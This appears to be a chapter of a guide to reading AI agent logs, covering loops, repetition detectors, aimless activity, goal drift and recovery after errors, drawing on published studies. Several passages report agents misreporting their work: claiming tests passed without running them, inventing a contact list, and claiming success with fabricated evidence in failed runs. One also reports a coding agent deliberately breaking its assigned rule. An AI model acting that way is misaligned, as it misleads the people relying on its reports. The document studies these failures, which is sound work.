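Chen and colleagues found that looping runs failed more often than other runs for all six models they compared. With compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 85% and 68%.

We can't tell from the failure rates alone how many of the failed runs would have succeeded without the loops. Hard tasks lead to both more failures and longer runs, and longer runs have more room for repeats. With compression, 4.1% of Qwen3-8B's first five steps were repeats, compared with 42.8% of steps 16 to 20 in the runs that got that far.

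Training an agent not to loop gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues collected the agent's own repeats and paired each with the first later action in the same run that was neither a repeat nor the same call. In the server example, the repeated search is the bad choice and marking the server as visited is the good one. They then used direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to favour one response over another, to make the good choice more likely. The method needs no information about which runs succeeded. These are the results on CodeGym with compression:

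| Model | Looping runs, before → after | Task success, before → after | Steps per task, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

The first row is the most informative. Training removed nearly all of Qwen3-8B's looping runs, yet the agent solved almost exactly as many tasks as before. Most of those loops evidently began when the agent was already failing, rather than causing it to fail.

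The trained agent had largely learned to stop earlier, which also helps to explain the result. Chen and colleagues took 250 saved points at which an agent had been about to loop and let the models choose the next action. The trained model repeated the old call 6.0% of the time, down from 15.6%. It was hardly any more likely to choose the action that had eventually broken the loop in the original run, but it submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%.

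Stopping earlier did not lower the solve rate on the 164 of 300 test tasks where the trained agent answered within four steps on average. The trained and untrained agents both solved 30.1% of their runs on these tasks, the trained agent in an average of 2.7 steps and the untrained agent in 13.0.

Most of the steps that training removed were not loops. The untrained agent took 15 steps per task, and fewer than four of them were exact repeats. Training removed more than ten steps per task, so at least six of those were steps the rule had not flagged. Success didn't fall, so many of the agent's non-repeated steps had also been useless.

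Success did rise for the larger models, by about seven percentage points for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, but this mostly recovered what compression had lost. Qwen3-14B solved 54.0% of the tasks with its full history and 45.1% with compression, and training raised that to 52.3%. One plausible explanation for the rise is that a more capable model makes better use of the steps it no longer wastes.

Other results from the same work show that loop rate and success rate can change independently. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on pairs collected from Qwen3-8B, its loop rate fell even further, to 9.3%, but its success rate also fell slightly, to 44.3%. When they trained Qwen3-8B only on pairs from other environments, it looped nearly as often as before, in 55.3% of runs, but its success rate rose from 25.1% to 31.3%.

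### Low loop rates that mislead

Loop rates mean little without step counts and success rates, because an agent that takes few steps has little chance to loop. When Qwen3-8B was trained with a higher learning rate, which makes each training update larger, it looped in only 0.7% of runs. But it also took just 1.6 steps per task, and its success rate fell to 19.3%.

Chen and colleagues found that shorter runs alone did not explain their main result. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, training still reduced the loop rate from 69.1% to 29.2%. This reduction is large, but much smaller than the one in the headline figures.

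A scaffold can also hide loops from the log. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that stopped repeated calls from running and returned the earlier result with a warning. Counting only the calls that ran, Qwen3-8B looped in 5.7% of runs, which looks as good as the trained agent's rate. But it still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, so its behaviour had not improved. A scanner should therefore read the calls the model proposed as well as those the scaffold executed.

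Interrupting a stuck agent didn't help much either. When the scaffold reminded the model that it was stuck, the loop rate stayed about the same. When the scaffold ended the run, success fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. That comparison comes from a single set of 300 runs, but it fits the shop log, where the agent sent a failing command three times and then solved the problem.

### Useful repeats and disguised loops

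Any rule based on repetition will sometimes flag sensible behaviour. Suppose the shop agent is waiting for blank mugs it has ordered. It checks the tracking page four times in a row and reads "In transit" each time. By both definitions the last three checks are loops, and the fourth would set off the OpenHands detector. But if the agent has nothing else to do until the mugs arrive, checking again is reasonable. Resending a request during a brief server outage is reasonable too.

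A small change to the tool can produce the opposite error. If the tracking page also prints the current time, no two results are identical, and the exact-repeat rule flags nothing however long the agent keeps checking. Request numbers in error messages have the same effect. Removing such details before comparing results solves this problem, but someone first has to look at the tool's output to see what to remove.

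Comparing the results is still worthwhile. With compression, 24.9% of Qwen3-8B's steps in CodeGym were exact repeats, and another 10.6% were repeated calls that returned new information. A scanner that compared only the calls would have flagged both groups, so about three in ten of its flags would have been on calls that returned new information.

Training against loops can also discourage useful repeats. Chen and colleagues examined 80 points at which an earlier call had returned a different result, so repeating it was reasonable. Qwen3-8B repeated the call 51.7% of the time before this training and 36.1% after it. The trained version still distinguished these cases from loops, where it repeated the call only 8.3% of the time.

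Exact matching misses loops in which the agent keeps changing the arguments. If it searches for "Smith", then "J. Smith", then "smith order", and finds nothing each time, no call is flagged because each one is new. Chen and colleagues counted such near-duplicates, which they defined as calls to the same tool with different arguments that either returned an identical result or differed only by a small edit. With the full history, these made up 46.7% of Qwen3-8B's actions, compared with 6.6% for exact repeats.

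The odds of failure were 1.6 times as high in runs with exact repeats as in runs without them. In runs with near-duplicate actions, the odds of failure were about a third lower than in runs without any. An agent often finds what it is looking for by trying a slightly different search, so flagging every near-duplicate would be a mistake.

Even that comparison is a poor test of which repeats are wasteful. Runs in which a repeated call returned something new had twice the odds of failure, a larger increase than for runs with exact repeats, although the new information is very unlikely to have caused the failures. Both kinds of repeat are probably more common in long runs on hard tasks, so a scanner tuned to predict failure may detect hard tasks rather than wasteful repeats.

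### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can recognise that two differently worded searches amount to the same attempt, and it can account for context, such as the time a delivery takes. But it must be given a definition to apply, and published definitions differ here too.

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck*, gave the model Kimi-K2 four criteria for a repetitive action. The action must be identical or functionally equivalent to an earlier one, come after negative feedback, produce no new information or change of state, and contribute nothing to the task. The repeats need not be consecutive.

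The judge's instructions include an example. An agent reopens a cabinet twice although it knows the cabinet is empty, and the judge should flag both attempts. When the agent later tries the cabinet with a key it has found, the judge should not flag the attempt, because the key is new. The agent then tries three times to put a microwave into a fridge that is too small. The judge should flag the second and third attempts, even though the agent words the third differently and exact matching would have missed it.

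Requiring negative feedback keeps some useful repeats from being flagged. A judge applying the criteria strictly would probably accept the repeated delivery checks, because "in transit" is not really a failure message. But the same instructions list checking an inventory several times without new items as an example of repetition, and an inventory check doesn't involve negative feedback either. A judge could therefore reasonably decide the delivery case either way. The judge is also supposed to look for frustration or confusion in the agent's thoughts, so the verdict depends partly on the agent's own commentary.

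Xu and colleagues used these labels to compare agents that chose from a list of complete actions with agents that filled in templates such as "move [object] to [object]". In AlfWorld, which has about 35 possible actions, agents repeated themselves less with the list, but in a science environment with about 500, most models did better with templates. The way the scaffold presented the choices therefore affected how much the same model repeated itself.

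*Efficient Agents* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a different definition, written for a judge that chooses the best of several candidate runs. It distinguishes "real loops", in which the observations, the action's output and the model's text are all identical and add nothing, from "benign repetitions", in which similar strategies vary in ways that lead to further progress. The judge should penalise real loops heavily and benign repetitions only slightly.

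Taken literally, this definition of a real loop is narrower than exact matching. At steps 3 and 4 of the shop log, the agent sent the same command and received the same error, but it worded its reasoning differently, so a strict judge would not call the steps a real loop. The three searches for variants of "Smith" fit neither category, since they vary but make no progress. The judge would have to decide such cases for itself, and two judges might disagree. Human raters also need clear rules when they use a category like "step repetition" from MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems.

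It makes sense to combine the methods by using the exact-repeat rule to find candidates, then having a judge or a person decide whether the agent had any reason to expect a different result each time. This test follows directly from the definition of strategy. The agent had such a reason in the delivery checks, because time had passed, but it had none at step 3 of the shop log. A judge can also apply the test to reworded attempts, but the rule doesn't flag those, so the judge has to read the whole log to find them.

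### Repeated text within one answer

Models can also get stuck while writing a single answer. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four states in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In direct answering, the model gives an answer without reconsidering. In effective reflection, it reconsiders a limited number of times, and this helps. In excessive reflection, it keeps returning to similar points after it has stopped making useful progress. In persistent looping, it repeats identical content until it uses up its token budget.

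None of the rules for repeated actions would detect such a loop, because it takes place within one step and may involve no tool call. In a run log it appears as one very long piece of reasoning, often cut off at the end. Distinguishing excessive reflection from persistent looping is also similar to the problem with reworded searches, because a program can easily find identical sentences but has more trouble detecting the same point made in new words.

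Zhang and colleagues identified the four states from the model's attention, meaning the weight it gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one. They measured how much attention went to the original prompt and how far the model attended to the same words in the prompt and in its own text. Across five models, their classifier averaged 89.8% on micro-F1, a standard measure of accuracy. In some cases, unusual attention patterns appeared before the repetition began. The method requires access to the model's internals while it runs, so a reader who has only the log can't use it.

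Remedies for repeated text don't necessarily work on repeated actions, because an agent can word its explanation differently each time and still make the same call. A common remedy is a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to use tokens it has already used. When Chen and colleagues applied one to Qwen3-8B, its loop rate in CodeGym rose from 57.3% to 65.7%. Choosing words more randomly, at a temperature of 0.7, did not help either. The agent looped in 63.3% of runs, which counts against the idea that loops like those METR saw in 2023 come mainly from a temperature of zero.

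## Recognising varied activity that makes no progress

Repetition checks compare an agent's steps with each other, so they miss an agent that does something new at every step but never gets closer to its goal. To find such runs, a reader has to compare the log with what the goal requires.

Some of the best public examples come from the AI Village, a project in which the organisation AI Digest has given groups of agents open-ended goals since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a shared group chat, and a goal usually lasts one to four weeks. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that OpenAI's models o3 and GPT-5 neglected assigned goals to work on spreadsheets "for weeks on end". When the agents were organising a live event, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, the others believed it, and the group lost more than eight hours. According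 to AI Digest's project timeline, agents given the goal of designing a benchmark and taking it wrote documentation for two weeks before a reminder got them to start testing themselves.

These are anecdotes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summaries, which carry a warning about inaccuracies, and Tekofsky calls the events existence proofs rather than controlled measurements. Neither Tekofsky nor AI Digest measured what share of the agents' steps was off-goal. The closest figure is a share of bug reports, not working time. During a week of debates, the agents stopped debating to document supposed software bugs and then could not reproduce 48% of them.

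### Milestones and the stretches between them

A reader can measure progress from a single log. Before reading it, the reader lists the intermediate states that the goal requires. The reader then marks the step at which the agent reached each state and counts the steps between one state and the next.

A milestone should be a state, not an activity. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) used a program to sort the actions in 21,120 bug-fixing runs into four phases: finding the relevant code, reproducing the bug, editing the code and validating the edit. The program's labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human raters on 320 actions. But an agent enters the editing phase as soon as it edits something, whether or not the edit helps. Better milestones would be "a new test fails on the original code" and "the same test passes after the edit".

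Milestones should also be things the agent can achieve by its own actions. The AI Village agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, although Tekofsky considers the later agents far more capable (*More capable AI, less money raised*). The total fell mainly because fewer people were following the project, and its followers had been the main donors. A milestone such as "a working donation page is online" would measure the agents' own progress better than the total raised.

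Evidence that an agent has reached a milestone should come from tool results. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with their logs. In one case, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had searched the text of the test files without running them.

In the made-up run below, the shop agent has 60 steps to cut the prices of three products by 20% and announce the cuts to all subscribers in a newsletter.

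| Steps | What the agent did | Milestone reached at the end | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Wrote a task list, looked up three prices | It knows the current prices | 4 |
| 5–10 | Changed and checked the prices | The new prices are live | 6 |
| 11–48 | Changed the task list 14 times, read 10 competitors' newsletters, wrote 9 notes on style, spent 5 steps on a draft | The draft gives the new prices correctly | 38 |
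| 49–52 | Checked the subscriber list and sent the newsletter | Every subscriber has been sent it | 4 |
| 53–60 | Redesigned the header of the newsletter it had just sent | None | 8 |

No call returned the same result as an earlier one, so the exact-repeat rule flags nothing. Checking the milestones singles out steps 11 to 48, the 38 steps the agent took to produce a draft. Whether 38 is too many depends on the task. If other runs reached the same milestone in about ten steps, the reader should find out what this agent was doing. If they took 35, writing a newsletter with these tools is slow. If the run had stopped at step 40, the reader should record the stretch as "at least 30 steps", since nobody knows when the draft would have been ready.

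The last eight steps came after the goal was complete. Some work at that point is sensible, such as checking that the emails arrived, but a new header could not change a newsletter that subscribers already had.

### Measuring task-list churn

Two simple ratios describe how an agent uses its task list:

completion ratio = tasks completed ÷ tasks created

plan-only share = steps that change only the plan ÷ all steps

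Suppose the newsletter agent created 20 tasks and ticked off eight. Two of the eight do not count as completed, because the agent ticked off "ask customers what they want" without contacting any customers, and the log contains no result for the other. The completion ratio is therefore 6/20, or 30%. The agent wrote the list at step 1 and changed it 14 times later, so the plan-only share is 15/60, or 25%. Within the long stretch, it is 14/38, or 37%.

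These numbers illustrate the calculation. The ratios are not validated measures, and there is no established level at which planning becomes churn. An agent can lower its completion ratio by listing every small idea, or raise it by splitting one job into ten trivial tasks. The ratios are most useful for comparing runs with the same task and scaffold.

The scaffold may require much of this activity. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces a planning prompt that requires the model to write a task list as its first action on any non-trivial job, mark each task as soon as it is done, and resend the complete list each time. An agent that follows these rules will produce many plan-only steps. Suppose that, of the 15 plan-only steps in the newsletter run, one created the list and five marked tasks as done. Then only the other nine, or 15% of the run, added, reworded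 or reordered tasks.

List tools can also distort the count. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool that replaces the entire list at once, so a carelessly written program would count every surviving task as new. The paper's scaffold also allows only one task in progress at a time. When the agent starts another, the scaffold moves the previous one back to "todo", which can look in the log as if the agent had changed its plan.

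A strategic agent should sometimes change its plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives a model judge useful questions for assessing a change: what triggered it, did the trigger justify it, and does the new plan correct the specific problem? Adding a task to shrink an image after the newsletter tool has rejected the image passes this test, but renaming a task when nothing has happened does not.

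Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 5,851 coding-agent sessions that real developers had recorded. Agents used structured task lists in 1,211 of them and made 24,066 list calls, or about 20 per session with a list. That count doesn't separate useful updates from churn, so we don't know how common churn is.

### Plans and notes that have no effect

An agent may also write a plan and then do something else. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced plans and logs to sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and executing, and calculated:

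divergence = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence ÷ number of planned steps)

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of steps that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. If an agent plans to read, write and execute, but reads, executes and then writes, the longest common subsequence contains two of the three planned steps, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

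In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, average divergence was 0.36, and agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so departing from a plan is poor evidence of aimlessness. Low divergence isn't good evidence of progress either. If an agent planned to read the price list but read the returns policy instead, the two steps would still match because both are "reading".

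Liu and colleagues also found that some departures from the prescribed plan were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy, and followed the plan more closely when it was hard. But some agents wandered, for instance into unrelated directories. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced the wandering and raised the success rate of all four models.

For each note, the reader should instead look for a later step where the agent opened it or acted on its contents. A note the agent never reopens may still have been useful while its text remained in the prompt. The newsletter agent's nine style notes were wasted if the draft would have been the same without them.

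During a four-day AI Village goal to beat difficult games, one agent, DeepSeek, wrote a library of gameplay "protocols". According to AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026), the automated system nudged it six times for not playing. An agent may also notice the pattern itself. A note in AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* describes a second session in a row that was meant to find gaps in the project's code but stopped at collecting data. Both cases are anecdotes, but a reader can check any log for the same pattern by asking whether the notes led to a game, a repair or whatever else they were for.

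### When the goal changes midway

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that it develops gradually through actions that each look plausible. This makes it harder to spot than a loop.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied goal drift in a simulated investment firm (*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, 2025). They instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The stocks were either profitable and polluting or clean and less profitable, so every purchase favoured one goal over the other.

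The researchers applied two kinds of pressure. In the first setting, the agent received emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and news about successful competitors, which gave it reasons to pursue the other goal but no direct order to change. In the second, the agent had instructions to pursue the other goal temporarily, for instance until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to its main goal. Some runs combined the two.

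Drift through action compares purchases with those in a baseline run, where the agent had the same goal but no pressure and no existing stocks:

drift through action = share of budget invested in line with the goal (baseline) − the same share (test run)

If the agent invested 80% of its budget in line with its goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction applies when the agent should have returned to its main goal. It is the share of the final portfolio still held in stocks from the temporary goal, minus the same share in the baseline. Negative values count as zero in both scores. Since both scores measure change from the baseline, an agent that always invests badly does not automatically count as drifting.

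The differences between models depended on the setting. When the agents had a plainly stated profit goal and faced pressure from emails and news, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted almost completely, scoring above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift for every model. With that wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs with a temporary goal, and it drifted noticeably through inaction only in the hardest case, where it scored 0.72. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 steps of the temporary goal.

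Inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, could buy the right stocks but keep the wrong ones. A reader who checks only what an agent did would miss this, so the list of milestones should also cover what the agent has to undo, with entries such as "the old stocks are sold".

Arike and colleagues ran two tests of why longer temporary phases caused more drift. In the first, they replaced that part of the history with one token repeated to the same length, and drift was mostly much lower. In the second, they emptied the history but left the portfolio as it was, and drift no longer grew with the length of the phase. So neither the amount of text nor a complicated portfolio explains the pattern well. The remaining possible cause is the agent's record of its own earlier actions, which the agent may simply continue.

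To test this pattern-matching explanation, the researchers replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings. More random strings led to higher drift scores, and the models that had drifted most in the original test were generally affected most. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers called the result only suggestive. The test is also flawed because an agent that copies random strings can't use its tools and gets the maximum drift score, although it has not adopted another goal.

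A long context doesn't explain every breakdown, either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that breakdowns in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, had no clear correlation with the context window filling up.

In the investment simulation, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. A log reader should therefore check whether another model wrote the early steps.

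After one type of takeover, several models identified the correct goal and invested new money in line with it but did not sell the old stocks. Some apparent drift also came from unclear instructions, as GPT-5-mini followed its goal much better once the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

An agent that drifts from its instructions may still be strategic. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and added code comments containing arguments against that rule. The rule for GPT-5 mini was to favour speed over an extra security check. By the ninth of twelve tasks, the model was breaking the rule in every run, and its messages indicated that this was deliberate. It was choosing actions for their effect on security, which is a different failure from aimless activity.

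Evidence from much longer runs suggests that agents rarely forget their goal. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build browser games from scratch, in runs that averaged about 1,000 model calls. They divided the runs into quarters and had a language model judge sampled actions. Between 96% and 100% of the actions still served the task. On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan in only 91.4% of sampled actions in the last quarter, often because the scope had grown with approval, but nearly all its off-plan work served the goal. An approved change of scope is adaptation, and the reader should judge later steps against the updated goal.

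Kimi K3 kept to the goal almost as well as the OpenAI models, but players rarely preferred its games. It spent 63.5% of its debugging on checks that never displayed the running game. A judge who asks only whether each action serves the goal would probably approve all of these checks.

An agent can also keep working on a goal that its operators have replaced. In *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an AI Village viewer wondered why the agents were fixing a configuration file when their goal that week was to start a blog. The file presumably belonged to an earlier project on poverty. This is one viewer's impression, but the operators knew the problem well enough to begin a later goal by asking the agents not to continue the previous one (AI Digest, 2025).

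### Exploration, preparation and waiting

Exploration can look aimless because the agent doesn't yet know what it will find. In the made-up run, the agent may have opened the ten competitors' newsletters to look for a good subject line, or it may have been distracted. Checking whether it later used anything from them helps to decide. If the agent adopted a subject line like one in the second newsletter, that visit contributed to the draft, but the eight visits after it still need a separate explanation.

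Findings can be useful without appearing in the result. Suppose the agent checks whether the newsletter tool supports discount codes, learns that it doesn't, and leaves them out of the draft. The check prevented a mistake. So the reader should look for any later choice that depended on the finding, including a decision not to do something.

Information may be worth gathering even if the agent never uses it. An agent that compares three email services and keeps the one it has could not have known beforehand that its current service was best. The fair test is whether the information could have changed a decision when the agent went looking for it. By that test, reading about other email services after the newsletter has gone out is hard to justify unless another newsletter is due.

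Preparation can also look more productive than it is. AI Village agents spent two weeks designing an experiment on people and recruiting participants. According to AI Digest, they collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed, then discovered that they had never implemented the conditions they wanted to compare. A milestone such as "different participants see different versions" would have revealed the omission before recruitment began.

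Deliberate waiting leaves almost no trace of its purpose in a log. In its summary of a week when the agents coached each other out of bad habits, AI Digest praises Gemini for 175 minutes of "productive silence", but a frozen agent could have been silent for just as long. To tell waiting from freezing, the reader needs to find what the agent was waiting for, preferably named before the wait began, and check whether the agent acted once it happened. If the shop agent has ordered blank mugs and pauses until they arrive, its next step should be to print them.

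## Judging adaptation and persistence after an obstacle

An obstacle changes what an agent can expect from its actions, so the next few steps are often the best evidence in a log of whether the agent was choosing actions for their effect. These steps are easy to misread, because an agent can keep going for a good reason or because it is stuck, and it can change course because it has understood the problem or because it is trying things at random.

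### A procedure for coding an obstacle

1. Locate the obstacle. Note the step where the agent's means failed and the step where the log first shows a sign of the failure.
2. Check that this sign was in the model's prompt at the time.
3. Write down the agent's own diagnosis, if it gave one.
4. Code the next five actions, and keep reading if the obstacle is still there.
5. Ask whether the new means fits the actual cause of the failure, and whether the agent is still pursuing the original goal.

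An agent can make the error that dooms a run many steps before any sign of it appears in the log. *Failure as a Process* analysed 1,794 runs of coding agents working in a command-line terminal. In the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7 and the first visible sign at a median of about step 16. In one run, the agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2, but the command failed without printing anything. The agent then built a website in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared at step 23. A reader can fault this agent for not checking which folder it was in, but can judge how it adapted only from step 23 onwards.

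Context compression may have removed the error from the prompt. Even if the error is still there, its position affects how the model responds. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with the same error text at different places in the conversation. Depending on the placement, a model might retry the call, correct it or stop. An agent that gives up may therefore be reacting partly to how its scaffold delivered the error.

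It is best to record the agent's diagnosis before looking at its fix. Otherwise, a reader may infer the diagnosis from the fix and then credit the agent because the two match. One agent in *Failure as a Process* had to create a shared folder at a particular location. It used sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the error "sudo: not found". The error meant that the program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command tried to create the folder without sudo and, only if that worked, to add a user group with sudo. The same error came back, which implies that the folder now existed, but the agent took the error as another refusal. It then built the folder somewhere else, set the access rights and carefully checked them. Moving the folder would have been a reasonable response to a lack of permission, but permission was not the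 problem, and the task required the original location.

Five actions is a reasonable window because successful recoveries in *Failure as a Process* took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. The shop agent also needed five steps to publish the mug after its image error. About half of successful recoveries take five steps or more, so the reader should keep reading if the obstacle is still unresolved after five actions.

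*AgentRoboCritic* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, has a useful rule for deciding when a recovery has happened. The rule is to read forward from each failed action to the first later action that shows a verified recovery. Recovery by a different route counts, as when an agent that failed to grasp a ball inside a cup picked up the cup with the ball in it. An action that achieves only its own immediate aim, such as raising an empty gripper after missing the object, does not count.

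### Six responses to one obstacle

Suppose the shop agent has to order 50 white 11-ounce mugs for delivery by Friday, for at most $200. It orders item WM-11 from the usual supplier, and the tool returns "Error: item WM-11 permanently discontinued". The agent could respond in any of these ways:

| Response | What the agent does next | Fits the cause? | Keeps the goal? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
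| Informed change | Finds another supplier and orders 50 matching mugs for Thursday, for $190 | Yes | Yes | Adaptation |
| Random change | Orders WM-11 again but pays by bank transfer | No | Yes | Persistence without adaptation |
| Same attempt reworded | Orders "white mug, 11 oz (WM-11)" | No | Yes | Persistence without adaptation |
| Lowered goal | Orders 12 mugs from a more expensive supplier and marks the task as done | Yes | No | Neither |
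| Request for help | Asks the owner whether cream mugs would do, and names a supplier that has them | Yes | Yes | Adaptation |
| Giving up | Writes that the mugs are unavailable and stops | No | No | Neither |

Ordering 12 mugs would be adaptation if the owner had agreed to a smaller order. A request for help deserves credit only if the answer could remove the obstacle, so "The order failed, what should I do?" is weaker than the question about cream mugs. Giving up can also be correct. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts stopping as a valid recovery when a task has no other route, but the agent in the last row had not looked for one.

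Agents often change course in the wrong direction. For each failed run in *Failure as a Process*, annotators marked the point after which the agent never recovered and identified what it mostly did from then on. It repaired the wrong problem in 24% of the runs, kept repeating the same approach in 15%, gave up quickly in 18%, ran checks that could no longer change the outcome in 28%, and claimed success with fabricated evidence in 15%. Repairing the wrong problem took up 39% of all the steps after that point, more than any other behavior. A scanner for repeated actions could miss much of this repair work because each attempt may be new. These shares come only from failed runs, so they don't show how agents usually respond to an obstacle.

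### When trying again is reasonable

Some obstacles go away by themselves. Suppose a notice tells the shop agent that the publishing tool has a fault, which is equally likely to be permanent or brief. If it is permanent, every try fails. If it is brief, each try has a one in two chance of working. Three failures in a row then have a probability of 1/8 with a brief fault and 1 with a permanent one, so after three failures:

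chance that the fault is brief = (1/2 × 1/8) ÷ (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/9

Even with a brief fault, the next try works only half the time, so its chance of working is 1/18.

| Failures so far | Chance that the fault is brief | Chance that the next try works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/18 |

Whether the agent should try again depends on what else it could do. Suppose it could sell the mug on a second website, which would take four steps and work half the time. We can roughly compare the options by dividing each one's chance of success by the number of steps it takes. The second website scores 1/8. A retry takes one step, so its score is just its chance of success, which is 1/6 after one failure and 1/10 after two. An agent that tries twice and then switches is therefore behaving sensibly, while one that tries a fourth time is ignoring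 a better route. A fourth try could still be worthwhile if there were no other route and the agent had steps to spare.

The error message can change the starting odds that a fault is brief. Zhu and colleagues simulated brief faults with messages such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" and permanent ones with messages such as "Tool Permanently Removed". After the second message, even one identical retry is hard to justify. The calculation also treats each try as independent, but an agent learns little more from three tries within a second than from one. An agent that expects a brief fault should therefore normally wait before trying again.

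A retry can also do harm. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests what models do when a tool call times out and they can't tell whether it went through. If the call was a payment, retrying might charge the customer twice, but not retrying might leave the order unpaid. The agent can retry safely if it reuses an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Without a key, checking whether the payment arrived is an informed response, even though it delays the next attempt.

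### Two tests of persistence

Everitt and colleagues ran the falling-tower and measurement tests alongside their main measure of how fully models use their abilities. They tested eight models in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the tests are still useful.

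When the tower collapses in the 15-block task, the model gets a message saying that strong winds knocked it down and that it can stop or start over. In one published log, a GPT-4 model's tower fell at five blocks. The model wrote that a tower might not be feasible in such wind, and stopped. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower fell at 11 blocks. It started again and finished all 15, taking 53 steps in total. Except for the Gemini models, the models ranked in the same order by average height reached as by their main goal-directedness scores.

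The agent may have cared about the tower and still stopped, because it had read the message that the wind was making construction very difficult. But the instructions listed no downside to another attempt, and there was no other way to build the tower, so an agent that wanted it had little reason to stop after one collapse.

In the measurement test, each reading of a block's height has a random error of about 10%, and the agent can take any number of readings. Averaging n readings reduces the typical error to 10% ÷ √n, which is 5% after four readings and 2.5% after sixteen. The test resembles progress-ratio tasks for people, in which participants must do more and more work for the same reward. Ranking the models by their median number of readings gave much the same order as the main scores, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Every model took fewer readings per block when estimating heights was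 only part of a larger task.

Everitt and colleagues used the median because some models, especially the weaker ones, got stuck repeating the same measurement, which made them look persistent. Suppose a model takes 5, 5, 6 and 5 measurements in four runs, then gets stuck in a fifth and takes 100. Its mean is 24.2, but its median is still 5. When the researchers used the mean, the ranking was much less clear.

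A log reader can also look at where the model spent its effort. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks. It measured each block once, then measured the two that looked tallest three more times each and didn't remeasure the others. A model stuck on one output would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

### Whether changing course leads to success

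Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, counted how agents responded to errors and compared the responses with the agents' scores. Nine models worked on 224 tasks with copies of Slack, Google Calendar and two other office services. The researchers coded 13 kinds of response in the 3,625 runs that contained at least one. For each model, they then compared the average score of runs with and without each response. Four of the responses are especially relevant here:

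| Response | Share of runs | Difference in score, lowest to highest model | Models that scored higher with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the correct value | 79.8% | +0.5 to +27.6 | 9 of 9 |
| Retried with changes | 49.8% | −16.9 to +2.6 | 2 of 9 |
| Changed strategy | 40.8% | −13.7 to +0.1 | 1 of 9 |
| Retried the same call | 12.1% | −36.2 to +0.8 | 1 of 9 |

As expected, repeating a failed call was associated with lower scores for almost every model, but so was changing strategy. Agents change strategy when they are in trouble, and hard tasks produce both more trouble and lower scores, so this result doesn't mean that agents should stick to a failing plan. Pysklo and colleagues give this warning, and it applies equally to the poor results for identical retries. Looking up the right value may have helped by removing a common cause of errors, or runs with that kind of error may have been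 easier to rescue. Agents waited before retrying in only 0.3% of runs.

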